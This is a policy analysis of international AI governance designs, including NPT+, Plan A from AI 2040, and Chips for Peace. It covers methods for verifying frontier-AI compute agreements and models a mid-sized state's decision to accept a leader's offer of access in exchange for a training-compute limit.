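Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the central idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, that an international body should do the dangerous work itself. They suggest a body with pooled resources could discourage competitors by being too far ahead to catch. They also propose an "NPT+", in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, subject to rules on its use and a duty to share its benefits.

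Their argument about timing matters for any leader's offer. A government unsure whether it will win a race has reason to limit the race and protect the losers, but it loses interest in doing so as it grows more confident. Trump's remark that a leader does not open up its technology fits this well. Other governments would therefore do better to seek binding terms while the leader is still unsure of its lead.

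*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would give poorer countries access to advanced models, and compares it with the IAEA's fuel bank. Unlike reactor fuel, which has one main use, a general-purpose model can help with medicine or with weapons, so the partnership might have to withhold the most useful models. Countries without reliable electricity or trained staff would also gain little from access alone.

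### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a "Plan A" scenario in which the United States and its main rival, China, agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040. Companies publish their AI research, so dozens of them catch up with the leaders. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others verify that it does. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the project's members put the chance of something like this happening at 5–20%.

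A long slowdown creates a commitment problem, because countries keep building data centres and could race much faster if the deal collapsed. Under Plan A, data centres built after the deal would be destroyed if it collapsed, which the project calls mutually assured compute destruction. But nobody can destroy published research, so if the deal failed after five years, China would still have the American methods it had read, and the United States would have permanently lost much of its lead.

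Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. This is the best objection to Plan A, and better verification would not answer it. The deal becomes plausible only if both governments fear their own AI more than they fear falling behind. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. By Kydd's standard, regulating first would be a better signal than a speech.

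| Design | Who decides | How others check | If a state breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Governments, using common standards | Inspectors, other members, national intelligence | It can lose chips and frontier models |
| Amodei's coalition | Leading democracies | Not specified | Not specified |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members, with votes based on investment | Oversight of large training runs | A non-member loses AI trade; founders can use kill switches |
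| Plan A | Each government, for its own companies | Open research and monitored data centres | New data centres are lost |

### What inspectors could see

Most of these designs rely on chips, because chips are physical and few companies make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | What it may expose |
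|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who received each chip | What the chip is computing | Size of military and commercial clusters |
| Location signal | That a chip is within a certain distance | That a silent chip is idle | Approximate location |
| Power and satellite data | Large sites and their rough capacity | Whether a site is training a model | When a site is busy |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the developer's records are true | Runs the developer never declared | Training methods, data and weights |
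| Inspectors on site | Whether equipment matches the declaration | Sites nobody has declared | Security weaknesses and staff knowledge |

Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out checks on exported chips that governments could introduce within about a year. A location check times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is, since the owner can add a delay, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

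Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, including its servers and cooling. But total power use is not enough to tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Training can make thousands of chips work and pause together, which may leave a pattern in the power records. An owner could hide that pattern with batteries or dummy calculations.

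An inspector can check a training run more directly by repeating some of it. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data it used. The inspector picks a saved copy at random, repeats the next stretch of training and checks that the result matches the next copy, allowing for small rounding differences. If 1% of the stretches are falsified and the inspector repeats 300 stretches chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one falsified stretch is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In a run of 100,000 stretches, this would add only 0.3% to the computing.

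To do this, the inspector needs the data and weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. A sealed computer could do the work and report only whether the results match, but both sides would have to trust that computer. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes pilot work on repeating computations and on devices that monitor the cables between chips. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in their success, but it also wants a red team with the right to publish negative results.

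Rules about how people use AI would be harder to check than rules about training. One example in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a rule that developers may run only approved AI systems, even inside their own companies. To enforce this rule, inspectors would need evidence about a developer's everyday computing as well as its few large training runs. The paper argues that what negotiators can verify will largely determine which rules they discuss.

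Hidden sites are the biggest gap in verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, treats the difficulty of proving that something is not happening as a separate problem. Kokotajlo answers that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. He estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost under $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

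The remaining 1% of computing capacity may become dangerous. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, four years from now, 1% of today's capacity could train models that need all of it today. Plan A would also publish the better methods that a secret project needed. The project would probably still be behind the open ones, as Kokotajlo argues, but it could pass a fixed threshold of dangerous ability.

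The trade-off between transparency and security is hardest to manage for weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that some AI agreements are workable, but that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons face severe political obstacles. It also predicts that research will reduce the cost and security risks of inspection. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to test verification methods, and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's cooperation.

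### A mid-sized state considers an offer

A leading power could offer another state guaranteed access to its best models if that state never trains a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations. Forethought's draft treaty uses the same limit. It would give cooperative non-members access to models, a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty.

How much the state gives up depends on how many chips it has. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. With 50,000 H100s, the state would need about 19 months to reach the limit, so it is giving up an option it can barely use. With 300,000, it could reach the limit in about three months, so it would be giving up much more by making the same promise.

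In this example, the state with 50,000 chips thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader will keep its word. The table applies the acceptance rule with invented payoffs, where *B* is the state's payoff if the leader keeps the deal, *L* is its payoff if the leader breaks the deal, and *A* is its payoff for refusing.

| Terms or circumstances | *B* | *L* | *A* | Least trust needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
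| The basic offer | 10 | −6 | 3 | 0.56 | No |
| A second supplier must step in | 10 | −2 | 3 | 0.42 | Yes |
| A working copy of the model stays in the state | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | Yes |
| The state gets only older models | 5 | −6 | 3 | 0.82 | No |
| Inspectors enter only the state's data centres | 7 | −6 | 3 | 0.69 | No |
| Good open-weight models are available | 10 | −2 | 5 | 0.58 | No |
| The leader denies chips to states that refuse | 10 | −6 | −2 | 0.25 | Yes |

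A second supplier is enough to change the answer, but one-sided inspections raise the trust needed back to 0.56. Open-weight models make refusal more attractive, but they also protect a state that accepts and is then cut off. Denying chips also changes the answer, although a state that signs for this reason will probably keep looking for chips elsewhere.

The local copy is the term that reassures the state most, but it is also the riskiest for the leader, because someone could steal it. If the leader keeps a key that can turn the copy off, the copy no longer insures the state against the leader. A third party could instead hold the key under published rules, much as the IAEA's Director General decides when to release fuel from the bank in Kazakhstan. The leader would also have to update the copy every few months, or the insurance would lose its value.

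The state should ask that "guaranteed" mean getting the same model as the leader's own customers, at the same time, with computing capacity reserved for it. It could partly check this by putting the same test questions to the model at home and through an ordinary account in the leader's country. This test would not reveal a better model that the leader kept for internal use, so the state would also need evaluators inside the company.

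As training methods improve, a non-member state could build better models without exceeding the limit of 10²⁷ calculations. Its fallback would then improve, and the leader would want a lower limit. Forethought's draft lets the international project change the number, so a non-member could be bound, as India was at Tarapur, by a condition that was not in the deal it had accepted. The non-member would be safer with a right to leave and keep its copy of the model whenever the project lowers the limit without its consent.
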